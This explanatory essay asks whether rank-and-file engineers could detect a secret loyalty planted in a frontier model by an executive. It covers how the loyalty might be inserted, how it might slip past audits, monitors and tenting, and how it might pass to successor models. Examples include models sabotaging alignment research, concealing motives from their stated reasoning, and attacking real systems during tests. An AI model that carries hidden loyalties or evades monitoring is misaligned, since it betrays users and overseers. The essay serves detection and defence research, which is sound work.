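# Could rank-and-file AI engineers detect a secret loyalty in a frontier model?

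## What is a secret loyalty, and why ask whether staff could detect one?

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition that someone has deliberately put into an artificial intelligence (AI) model so that it advances the interests of a particular person or group. Researchers worry about it mostly in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because governments, armies and businesses are giving them more and more work. One worry is that a leader of a company that builds these models, such as its chief executive, could in principle have one made that appears to serve everyone but in fact serves him. The question here is whether he could do this without the company's ordinary engineers finding out. These engineers work on or with the models, but none of them can change the production model alone or read all the training data and records.

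Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. They call that actor the principal, which might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or someone else with power. This definition doesn't specify whether the loyalty must be intended, so it could include a model that came to favor its maker by accident. The summary of the paper in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* excludes that case by adding the condition that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

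### How a model comes to behave as it does

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Developers set the weights by training the model, rather than writing its behaviour line by line as they would with ordinary software. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public internet, and acquires language and general knowledge as it does so. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. At intervals they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

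Tampering is harder to spot in a trained model than in ordinary code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas the effect of a poisoned training example blends into the model's learned behaviour. They also note that most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to corrupt it.

Customers never use the bare weights. The operator gives the model a system prompt, a set of text instructions that comes before the user's message, and may add filters, search and other tools. These additions make up the deployment layer, and a hidden preference could be there or in the weights.

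Someone with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer does. Someone with white-box access can also read or alter the model's weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer.

### Two dimensions

Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyal behaviour appears, from one narrow, attacker-defined trigger to a continuous assessment of every situation. Action-space breadth is the range of actions the model may take, from a single action the attacker fixed in advance to any action the model judges useful to the principal. The table gives an example for each combination of narrow and broad, using an invented chief executive named Garrow as the principal.

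| | The attacker fixed the action | The model selects the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | When a document carries a certain reference number, the model leaves Garrow's name out of its summary. | When it helps to prepare a vote of the company's board, and at no other time, the model does whatever is likely to help Garrow. It may soften a finding or move an option to an appendix. |
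| **Broad activation** | In any conversation where the advice would seem natural, the model recommends an investment fund that Garrow owns. | In all its work the model acts on openings to help Garrow. It may mark down a rival's grant application one day and leave a gap in an audit script the next, then do nothing for a month because the risk of discovery is high. |

The omitted name is the mildest of these. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, is most concerned about the other three combinations. His example of a narrow condition with free choice of action is a model that recognises when it is doing AI alignment research, sabotages the work and ensures that its successor inherits the loyalty.

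Both dimensions affect what staff might see. If the activation condition is narrow, most employees will never encounter the behaviour. If the model is free to choose its actions, they have no particular output to look for. A broad activation condition creates more chances for someone to discover the loyalty by accident, though that advantage shrinks as the model gets better at choosing when to act.

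The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* lists three forms the favour can take: the model promotes the principal's interests, works harder and drops its usual restrictions when it believes a request comes from the principal, or thinks too highly of the principal and trusts his word too readily.

### Backdoors, open loyalties, accidents and bias

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, usually a fixed trigger with a fixed result. The boundary between backdoors and secret loyalties is blurred. Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first experimental models with secret loyalties. Their paper, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, describes a secret loyalty as one type of backdoor and places their models between a traditional backdoor and a fully general loyalty. The newer concept adds a principal, the party the model serves.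 Research on backdoors has mostly measured how reliably a trigger produces an output, while an investigator of a loyalty has to ask who gains. Banerjee and Aarne instead distinguish the two by how capable the model is. They argue that the same tampering might produce a crude bias in a weak model and autonomous scheming in a strong one.

An open loyalty may be a bad idea, but people can respond to it. If a company's published specification states that its model puts the company's instructions above the user's, customers can object or leave, and regulators can intervene. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such loyalties. People can't use those remedies against a loyalty that is hidden from them.

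Accidental misalignment means that a model ends up with aims its developers never intended. The table in *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes an aim's origin from its content. An employee who tampers with post-training data to make a model serve him has created an intentional loyalty. A badly designed reward could also accidentally make a model loyal to the chief executive. Only the employee's model has a secret loyalty in the strict sense, but a user might see identical answers from both. The essay mentions Grok, the chatbot that looked up Elon Musk's views before answering, as a possible real case of the accidental kind.

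Ordinary bias favours an opinion or a type of answer, and it tends to show whenever the subject comes up. Banerjee and Aarne consider broad political bias fairly easy to detect because evaluators can prompt the model repeatedly on sensitive topics. A secretly loyal model favours a person. If that person cares about animal welfare, the loyal model will promote it, as will a model that values animal welfare for its own sake, but the loyal model would change its position if he changed his. Testers will seldom see this happen, so they may be unable to tell from a handful of outputs which kind of model they have.

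### Why staff might be a check

What engineers can see matters because of an argument that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* observes that even dictators rely on soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to produce, and that these people's reluctance to carry out unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on rulers. If AI systems that obey one leader can do the same jobs, the leader no longer needs those people, and their reluctance is no longer a check.

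In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought it would be very difficult to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. The deception that developers could then train into models was basic and easy to discover, and training it in took people a lot of technical work. They expected the automation of AI research to change this. A chief executive with sole use of an AI system capable enough at research could have it do all the work, and few human developers might remain to watch the process. Once one generation of internal systems was loyal, the executive could instruct it to make the next generation loyal too.

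Engineers can therefore resist a leader by refusing to work while he needs their labour, and they can still raise the alarm once he no longer needs it. But they can only raise the alarm about something they know of, and a secret loyalty, unlike an improper order, doesn't require anyone to tell them about it. Engineers who do know of a problem may still fail to stop it. In one of the report's invented scenarios, engineers press for extra ethical limits on a system that will replace senior staff, and management talks them out of it by arguing that the limits would hurt productivity.

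The replacement is well under way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) compiles what the companies have disclosed. As of November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company merged. Dedicated human safety reviewers looked at less than 0.01% of what AI agents did inside the companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag an estimated 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read around 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. This estimate covers only the company's most-used internal platform and presumably leaves out what engineers read of their own agents' work, so it understates how much people see. Senior staff still made the consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, while the number of people handling the work directly has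 been falling relative to the amount of work.

### Could leaders do it, and could they do it yet?

Banerjee argues that senior insiders are unusually well placed because they have direct access to the training infrastructure, can use "helpful-only" models (versions without the usual refusals) and can get around security and monitoring requirements. Banerjee also says their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over. Banerjee and Aarne add that executives can often override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need and may influence the internal reviews that would otherwise catch them.

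Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think an executive at a leading AI project is the most likely beneficiary of a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne rate hostile states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, and they point out that junior researchers with hands-on access attract less attention than executives do. The two views differ partly because Banerjee and Aarne's ranking covers every kind of tampering with a model, including sabotage.

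Banerjee argues that a catastrophic secret loyalty requires three conditions at once. Training must produce the loyalty the principal wanted, not a distorted version of it. The model must be able to conceal that loyalty from its developers. It must also be capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to help the principal much. He thinks the training condition is met or nearly met, and expects the capability condition to follow once AI can automate AI research. He is least sure about concealment, because developers can monitor a model's written reasoning and deny it private channels of communication. He expects all three conditions to hold within a few years. Davidson sets a similar threshold in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, where he says such attacks become potentially catastrophic when AI reaches the level of human experts at AI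 research.

The attacker also has to solve a version of the alignment problem, as *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes, and be confident that he has solved it. Otherwise, he may hand power to a model with some other hidden aim. This risk may not deter a reckless attacker. The same essay allows that many attackers might accept a 90% risk of losing control for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

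Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf. They meant only the most sophisticated loyalties, which need no specific trigger, and they regard simple backdoors as already feasible. Two findings reported by Pistillo and colleagues make this judgement look less secure. AI agents "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, meaning that they did most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised and approved. Standard alignment evaluations also recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The first finding suggests that models are gaining the capabilities a sophisticated loyalty would require, and the second suggests that such a loyalty might escape detection, though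 neither shows that one is possible today.

### Noticing, identifying and proving

"Detect" can mean at least three things, and staff might manage one without the others. Suppose an engineer asks the model to summarise a critical news article about the imaginary Garrow, and the summary leaves out the most damaging paragraph. She has noticed something odd, but models often drop paragraphs, so she may well file a bug report and go back to work.

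To identify a loyalty, she needs a pattern that points to a beneficiary. She could run matched controls, giving the model the same article with another executive's name, and repeat the comparison often enough to rule out chance. She would then want to check whether the model also favours Garrow in other situations where he has something at stake. Even a clear result would show only that the model favours him, not that anyone intended it, so on the strict definition she would still have only a suspected secret loyalty.

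Proving who inserted a secret loyalty takes evidence about people. An insertion may leave traces in logs, training data, the history of code changes or the differences between saved weights, and *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that incriminating traces are more likely for a deliberate insertion than for an accident. Knowing whom the model favours proves little by itself. The essay also suggests that a simple fondness for an employee would probably justify further investigation of the model but not of the employee. The inference is weaker the more prominent the person is in the training data, so it is especially weak for a famous chief executive. A loyalty that seemed designed to stay hidden would be more incriminating. The ability to prove responsibility also matters for deterrence, because fear of a penalty can deter an insider only if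 investigators are able to connect the act to him.

The three need not come in that order. An engineer who finds an unexplained change in the training records may learn who made it and when before anyone has seen the model behave strangely.

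## What can an ordinary engineer at a frontier AI company see?

An engineer at a frontier AI company tends to know her own part of a model's development in detail and the rest in outline. How well she could detect a secret loyalty depends on her job, the company's access rules and how much of her colleagues' work AI systems now do. Companies publish little about who can read or change what, and most of what they publish concerns the model's weights, because they worry about theft.

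### What the companies have disclosed

In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* proposed that nobody have standing access to the most critical systems. An employee who needed access would ask a coworker for it temporarily and give a business reason. The proposal covered every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying a frontier model.

By May 2025, Anthropic had a two-person rule for access to its model weights. As Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes, an employee must identify herself with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person to authorise the request. The permission expires after a limited time. Elsewhere, staff get only the access their role requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists "other sensitive resources" under the same two-person rule, with some details redacted.

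Most Anthropic engineers therefore probably have only black-box access to the production model, as customers do. But they use the model all day and can often try versions that nobody outside the company has seen.

OpenAI has restricted information as well as weights. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which relays a Financial Times report, employees can open only the projects they have specific clearance for, a practice known as tenting. People developing the reasoning model o1, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that tenting restricts code, data and even conversations between teams. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* attributes the story to unnamed people close to the company. The story describes the middle of 2025, and OpenAI may have changed the rules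 since then.

People can also gain access that the rules don't allow. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. This access was available for several weeks and included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of it in April 2026 from a tip from outside the company.

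### Six jobs

The table combines these disclosures with guesses based on how the jobs generally work, and the last column shows which is which. The guesses won't fit every company, and at a small company the same person may do several of these jobs.

| Role | Can probably read | Can probably change | Probably can't see | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Product engineer** | The production system prompt for her product, filter settings, user complaints | The prompt and the tools around the model, usually after a colleague's review | The weights and most training data | Anthropic documents that complaints reach staff. The rest is inferred. |
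| **Pretraining data engineer** | Lists of sources, filtering code, samples of the text | Filters and the mix of sources | Most individual documents, which are too many to read, and their effect on the finished model | Inferred |
| **Post-training researcher** | Examples, reward definitions and run records for her part of the training | Those examples and rewards, and experimental copies of the model | Other teams' data and the reasons for their choices | Anthropic documents the approval rule for weights. The rest is inferred. |
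| **Interpretability researcher** | Activations, and perhaps weights, of the versions she studies | Experimental copies | Much of the training data, and any version nobody has given her | As for the post-training researcher |
| **Security staff** | Access logs, alerts, records of code changes | Permissions and monitoring rules | Whether a permitted change to the training has a sinister purpose | Anthropic documents central logging and automated alerts. The rest is inferred. |
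| **Executive** | Nearly anything he can justify asking for | Priorities, staffing, who has clearance, and perhaps the model itself through other people | Technical detail he has no time or skill to follow | Inferred, partly from Banerjee and Aarne's account of how executives can override controls |

In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or a closely related role. Their tools can show that an account opened a file at 3 a.m., which helps them catch theft. But a researcher who edits a reward definition during working hours, with permission, appears to be doing her job. To notice a problem with the edit, someone has to understand what it will teach the model, and security staff mostly have no reason to know that.

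Internal-only models need separate treatment because who can see them varies so much. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies run their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before it was announced. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had two unreleased successors to its Mythos 5 model and that employees were using the stronger one heavily. During such a period, almost the only people who could notice anything wrong are employees and any outside testers the company lets in. Employees who know the technology well and use the model heavily have a real chance of coming across a broad loyalty.

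Other internal models get much less attention. In February Anthropic listed some that it used only for narrow purposes, such as producing training data or scoring answers during reinforcement learning. Few employees would have a reason to talk to one of these models. But if one favoured someone, the production model might learn that preference from it, even if nobody had written a biased example.

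Claude Gov is a version of Claude for national security work that refuses fewer requests. It runs on secret and top-secret networks, its users need clearances, and in February Anthropic said that it did not monitor their use. In Anthropic's evaluation, the most capable Claude Gov model got roughly the same results as the ordinary version. But Anthropic's engineers couldn't learn from daily use how the model behaved in government use, where a loyalty could be very useful to its principal.

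### Why the pieces may never meet

Suppose someone has made a model loyal to Garrow, the invented chief executive, and the work has left traces in three places. A pretraining data engineer samples some documents and finds several admiring articles about him, which doesn't surprise her because he is famous. A post-training researcher sees that the highest-scoring answers are rather gentle about his business plans, and supposes that another team is trying to make the model less harsh about living people. A product engineer gets a complaint about a summary that left out the most damaging paragraph of a news story about him.

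Each trace has a mundane explanation, which is usually correct. The traces look suspicious only when someone puts them together, and none of the three employees has a reason to contact the other two. Under tenting, the product engineer might not know that the relevant training project exists or whom to ask about it, and a colleague with clearance might not be allowed to answer.

The complaint could still start an investigation, but engineers would have many others to consider. Anthropic says it is more likely to set up well-staffed efforts for major problems and less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. This is a sensible way to ration engineers' time, but it means an oddity about one man in one summary would probably be a low priority. Anthropic also says its follow-up investigations may not reliably catch subtle misalignment when there is no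 conclusive evidence.

The division of labour only partly protects the attacker. Engineers change teams and talk at lunch, and companies employ alignment and interpretability researchers whose job is to look for what others have missed. If the installation needed help from several teams, each would also have to accept some explanation for the strange work, and engineers could compare those explanations. But if the changes were confined to one team's part of the training, the other teams would have nothing to compare.

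### Protection from theft can get in the way

Companies limit access to model weights mostly to prevent theft. A foreign government could bribe anyone who has access or hack their laptop, so a careful company keeps the number of such people small. But this also leaves fewer people who might notice tampering.

Anthropic designed its published security standard to protect against most attempts to steal model weights, including attempts by "basic insiders", employees who have no access to the systems that process weights. The standard does not cover "sophisticated insiders", employees who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. In February 2026 Anthropic kept this exclusion and explained that defending against this group would take more security investment than it had yet made. So the standard is not designed to stop the people best placed to tamper with the model.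 A chief executive who can request access to the weights would fall into this group.

With a second approver, at least one other person knows that someone asked for the weights and why. How much this helps depends on whether the approver can refuse and whether anyone checks what the requester did afterwards. An employee asked to approve a request from the head of the company might not feel able to refuse.

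Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar at Forethought warn that a leader could demand exclusive access to the most advanced capabilities on grounds of security or productivity. Staff would find this hard to judge, since an honest leader who feared spies might ask for something similar. Davidson and his colleagues recommend security that is "robust against senior executives", and also that companies share information about what their models can do and how they are using their computing power. Sharing this information would give more people the chance to notice a large training run with no obvious purpose.

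Protecting a model from theft can make tampering harder to detect, but companies can reduce this conflict. A thief has to take a copy of the weights, which run to several terabytes. An engineer looking for tampering needs to read records, sample training data and question the model, and can do most of this without moving the weights. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its secure environments, which hinders a thief much more than it hinders the engineer. Tenting hampers detection far more than these limits do because it restricts what people know. A company could in principle let hundreds of employees examine a model that almost none of them could copy.

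It isn't clear that companies are heading that way. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic said that it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, after building prototypes to learn how much this would reduce productivity. Isolation could shut out possible witnesses, depending on who is allowed inside. According to the same page, Anthropic redacts the public version of the roadmap but shares the full text with all full-time employees, which is a small example of openness within the company.

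### Does automation remove the witnesses?

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson notes that people seizing power today have to offer ideologies and justifications that supporters can rally behind. On a smaller scale, a chief executive who needed ten engineers to build a secret loyalty into a model would need a cover story that all ten believed, but may only have to give an automated researcher an instruction.

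Much of the relevant work has already moved to AI. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic produced that figure itself, as well as the later ones for code written and research led by Claude, and it used its own models to rate who had led the research. The company's August risk report was more modest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

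These percentages don't show how closely people looked at the code. In February, Anthropic reported that most users of its internal coding tool let it change code and run simple commands without asking them first. When the tool did ask, users' review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the request. Anthropic thought this was probably because nearly all such checks turn up nothing malicious, so people stop being careful. Employees still often skimmed or read the tool's output.

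An engineer can keep her job but notice much less once AI does more of the work. If her manager asks her to write a data filter with a special exception for articles about Garrow, she will want to know why, but she may never see the exception if Claude writes the filter and it is one line in the fortieth change she approves that day. Companies can also stop running reviews that catch nothing for a long time. Anthropic used to check a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against its published principles for Claude, but no longer does so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

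On the other hand, AI can read far more than people can, and companies have begun to use it to monitor their own work. In February, a supervisor built on Claude examined at least 10% of the code edits and commands for more than 90% of Anthropic's employees and raised about 10,000 alerts a week. By the end of August, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI tightens controls*, OpenAI claims "universal monitoring for risky actions and misalignment" wherever its Astra model works as an agent, including in training. When humans did all the work, nobody read such a large share of it. But the company decides where an automated alert goes, whereas a human who comes across something improper can refuse to continue or tell a friend at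 another company.

### The instruction in the chat log

Banerjee expects anyone installing a secret loyalty to use an automated researcher, because he thinks one person would probably find the task too hard without substantial help from AI. He also expects the attacker to wait until AI can do AI research, when a loyal model could pass the loyalty on.

Banerjee thinks the same method exposes the attacker, because at some point a human has to tell the automated researcher what to do. That message must be in something close to ordinary language and specific enough to act on, and he thinks the sender probably can't disguise it easily. Defenders could then monitor people's requests to the AI, which should stay readable even when the AI's own work becomes too complicated for people to follow.

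A surviving message of this kind would be excellent evidence because it could show who wanted the loyalty and that it was deliberate. The model's behaviour can't establish either of these. But an executive who recruits human helpers can give them orders in person, without leaving a record.

But the argument needs several things to go right. The company has to record the conversation. In February, a fairly small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of the Claude supervisor, for example because they were handling user data that required more privacy than it could provide. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, points out that monitoring in August still missed some employees and some use on sensitive computing clusters. An executive's conversations with an AI would presumably be among the most confidential in the company, and he could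 easily ask for an exemption.

Someone also has to read the log in time. A letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office concerns incidents in which the company's models attacked real systems during tests. By Anthropic's account, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. The evidence was in the test transcripts, but the company did not begin reviewing them until July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

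Whoever reads the logs must also look for the right thing. Anthropic built its supervisor to catch a model taking misaligned actions, and in one early test it caught 91% of 187 staged examples of subtle attacks. But an automated researcher that installs a loyalty on an executive's orders is doing what its user asked, so a monitor that checks for disobedience may not flag it. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. That would come closer to catching a secret loyalty. Banerjee himself isn't confident that companies have the necessary monitoring and logging in place today.

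Timing also matters, because a human may give the incriminating instruction only once. After secretly loyal models start building their own successors, no human needs to repeat it, and the AI systems that search the logs might by then share the loyalty.

Even if all of this works, only people allowed to read the log can see what it recorded. Ordinary engineers almost certainly can't open the chief executive's conversations. In February, very few people seem to have been able to come across such a message through Anthropic's supervisor. An AI control researcher, a specialist in limiting what an untrustworthy model could do, read AI-written summaries of the alerts and about 20 full transcripts a week.

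## Is a loyalty easier to notice in the system prompt than in the weights?

A loyalty is usually easier to notice in the system prompt than in the weights, at least for anyone who can read the live prompt. An instruction to favour Garrow, the invented chief executive, would be a sentence in English, whereas nobody can find a trained preference for him by reading billions of weights. But perhaps only a few people can read the live prompt, and a product has several other places where someone could bias its answers.

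### One question on its way through a product

Suppose the manager of a small pension scheme asks a company's chatbot whether to invest the scheme's money in a certain fund. She doesn't know that Garrow owns it.

Many products first pass a question to a router, a program that picks which model will answer. Someone who wanted to help Garrow could have the router send questions about his fund to a weaker model that seldom finds fault with anything. The engineers who maintain the router could see such a rule, and anyone with access to logs of which model answered could probably detect it too. Customers see only the answer, and an odd answer can have an innocent explanation. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who has studied routing, told Fortune (2025) that he believed, but couldn't confirm, that GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, which introduced subtle contradictions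 into the combined answer.

Outsiders can test whether a provider has switched models, but not easily. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models asked to identify themselves gave at best their family name and developer, and that a one-line system prompt claiming another identity often overrode even that. They also point out that a dishonest provider could recognise likely test questions and send only those to the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a statistical test that scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. When a provider secretly used another model for one request in ten, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it from 200 requests in 13 of 16 set-ups. However, the tester needs the advertised model's weights, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. The test also treats default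 system prompts as legitimate, so it isn't designed to detect an instruction to be loyal in one.

The product then puts its system prompt before the question. The product team can normally read this text, and outsiders can try to get the model to repeat it. A crude instruction to recommend Garrow's fund would alarm any colleague who read it, but a system prompt can bias the model without one. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) gave eight models identical facts about an investment and varied two sentences of the system prompt that stated whom the model reported to. Projected profit was either just above or just below the target that would earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus, and cutting the investment would raise profit. When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared with an extra 4.3% for models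 that reported to an outside auditor. When the spending did not affect whether profit met the target, the risk to the bonus made no detectable difference to the recommendations.

The effect was small. The gap between the chief executive and the auditor narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, three of the eight models showed no significant tilt, and all eight are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Still, the effect came from the sentence "You report directly and are accountable to CEO David Reyes", which a product engineer could read many times without seeing a problem. In one trial the model calculated in its written reasoning that the cut would secure the bonus, but left this out of the explanation it gave the chief executive. An engineer who could read the reasoning would have a better chance of noticing the tilt than one who saw only the prompt and the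 answer.

If the product searches the web, someone could remove critical articles about the fund from the results or move favourable ones to the top. The model might then summarise those results fairly, so a test of the model alone would find nothing. The search engineers could see the rule that changes the results, and the customer could repeat the search elsewhere and compare the sources.

Next the model writes its answer, and any trained preference for Garrow affects what it writes. Neither the company's engineers nor the customer can find such a preference by reading anything in the product. They can only infer it from many answers or look for it with the specialised methods that later sections cover.

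Finally, a filter may check the answer and block or replace it. Someone could set one to remove warnings about Garrow's fund, and the engineers who maintain the filter could see that rule too. Outsiders have detected real filters. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, intercepted the traffic between their own browsers and five Chinese chat services. They found blocks on questions, search results and answers. Some services sent a nearly complete answer to the user's machine before replacing it with an error message, and some sent search references that the browser never displayed. A filter that dropped one sentence before the answer left the server would be much harder to detect this way.

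### Quick changes and lasting ones

The table compares changes to the deployment layer with trained dispositions. Companies don't publish the timings or numbers of people, so those figures are estimates based on how such work generally goes.

| | Change to the prompt, routing or filters | Trained disposition |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Minutes to days | Days to months, including tests |
| **People needed** | One person with permission, plus a reviewer if the company requires one | Usually several, though perhaps one with a capable AI researcher |
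| **Readability** | Anyone with access can read it, but may not see what it does | Nobody can read it in the weights. The training data or records may reveal it. |
| **Persistence across model versions** | It survives only if the company keeps the text or rule for the next model | It stays in every copy of the model and may pass to models trained on its answers |
| **Reversibility** | Someone can undo it in minutes, though the edit history may remain | It takes more training or a direct edit to the weights, and someone has to know what to remove |

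A system prompt is easy to change back, so honest staff can fix a bad one the same day. A culprit could also bias a product for the afternoon of a board vote and restore the old text by evening. Engineers would then have to find the change in the edit history, where most of them have no reason to look.

A sentence can also stay in a prompt longer than expected. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared 12 versions of the system prompt Anthropic has published for its Claude Sonnet models. On average, the words added and removed in each new version totaled about 1,300. An extra sentence could go unnoticed among so many changes, and then stay because nobody knows whether it is safe to delete.

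The censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 illustrates how trained behaviour persists. It favours the Chinese government's position, but it isn't a secret loyalty, because Chinese law openly requires it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the censorship carried over even to models distilled from R1, meaning smaller models trained to imitate its answers. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups have changed R1's political behaviour without retraining it from scratch. They could do this because the weights are public and they already knew which behaviour they wanted to change.

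### Comparing the product with the bare model

The simplest way to tell whether a bias comes from the deployment layer or the weights is to ask both the full product and the bare model the same question, running the bare model without a system prompt, router, search or filters. If the answers differ, something in the deployment layer is probably causing the difference. If they agree, the deployment layer probably isn't biasing that answer, but the weights may still be.

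Suppose an engineer suspects that her company's chatbot favours Garrow's fund. As a control, she makes up a fund with the same fees and past returns but a different owner. She asks about each fund 500 times in the product and 500 times in the bare model, and counts how often each one recommends the fund. The table gives three invented sets of results.

| What is going on | Garrow's fund, product | Garrow's fund, bare model | Twin fund, product | Twin fund, bare model |
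|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tilt in the deployment layer** | 62% | 31% | 30% | 31% |
| **Broad tilt in the weights** | 62% | 61% | 30% | 31% |
| **No tilt, or a narrow one in the weights** | 31% | 31% | 30% | 31% |

If the bias is in the deployment layer, the product recommends Garrow's fund twice as often as the bare model does, but doesn't recommend the twin any more often. The engineer can then add the system prompt, search and filters to the bare model one at a time to see which one makes the rate jump.

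If the weights contain a broad bias, the product and the bare model give almost identical answers, so someone who compared only those two would conclude that nothing was wrong. Testing with the twin fund reveals the preference, but not whether anyone intended it.

Even when all four rates are close to 30%, the model may have a loyalty that the engineer's questions rarely trigger. The experimental loyalties in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* appear only when the conversation has certain features. If the model favours Garrow's fund only when the user controls a very large sum, and one question in 500 mentions such a sum, the overall rate will barely move.

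Sample size matters too. With 500 answers, each rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Most people would collect fewer than 20 answers, and even with 20 the margin is about 20 points, so she could easily mistake chance variation for a loyalty.

Even a clear difference doesn't rule out a loyalty in the weights. A trained loyalty might be triggered by something only the product supplies, such as the wording of its system prompt. The engineer could check by giving an older model the same prompt. If the tilt disappears, the newer model's weights are probably contributing to it.

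DeepSeek-R1 shows why it is worth testing a model outside the company's own app. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that R1 censored itself even when run locally, so at least part of the censorship is in the weights. They write that such behaviour had previously appeared mainly in web-based chatbots. They collected about 10,000 questions that R1 censored and that three other models didn't flag as harmful. In 97% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. DeepSeek's app adds filters, so someone who tested only the app could have blamed the filters for all of the censorship.

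The comparison works only if both versions use the same weights. Fortune (2025) found that a version of R1 running on a laptop would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. That version was a distilled model with eight billion parameters (weights), built on a different company's model. Its weights therefore differed from those of the online service, so the result doesn't show that the censorship was only in the online service.

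Outsiders often can't get access to a model without added filters or prompts. Programmers can use an API to send questions to many models directly from their own software, but the provider may have put filters or a default prompt there too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned server errors to sensitive questions sent through an API, which suggests that a filter blocked the questions before they reached the model. For closed models, *Six misconceptions about large language models* calls the boundary between weights and filters "empirically opaque".

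An engineer inside the company is better placed than someone outside it, because she can send questions to the model both with and without its system prompt. She doesn't need to read the weights. But she has to trust that the version labelled "bare" has no hidden prompt and is the same model that customers use.

### What users can extract

A model processes the system prompt as text when it answers, so it can often repeat or describe the prompt. Some users ask for it directly, while others persuade the model to reveal it over several turns. Users can sometimes also find the prompt in software on their own computers or in the company's published documents.

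*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated such conversations with 41 models and reported success with every one, counting it as success when repeated attempts gave similar descriptions. Only one model, xAI's Grok, supplied its prompt text. Another 29% gave a detailed account of their rules, and the remaining 68% gave only a basic identity and some generic guidelines. In tests with known prompts, telling the model not to reveal its prompt reduced extraction quality by only 6%.

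Those results are bad for a company that wants to keep its general instructions secret, but extraction could still miss a single loyal sentence. Zheng and colleagues measured how close the overall meaning of the extracted text was to the original, so a version that missed only one line about Garrow's fund in a long prompt would still score very well. They also acknowledge that for most commercial models they could measure only whether repeated attempts agreed, not whether the extracted text was accurate.

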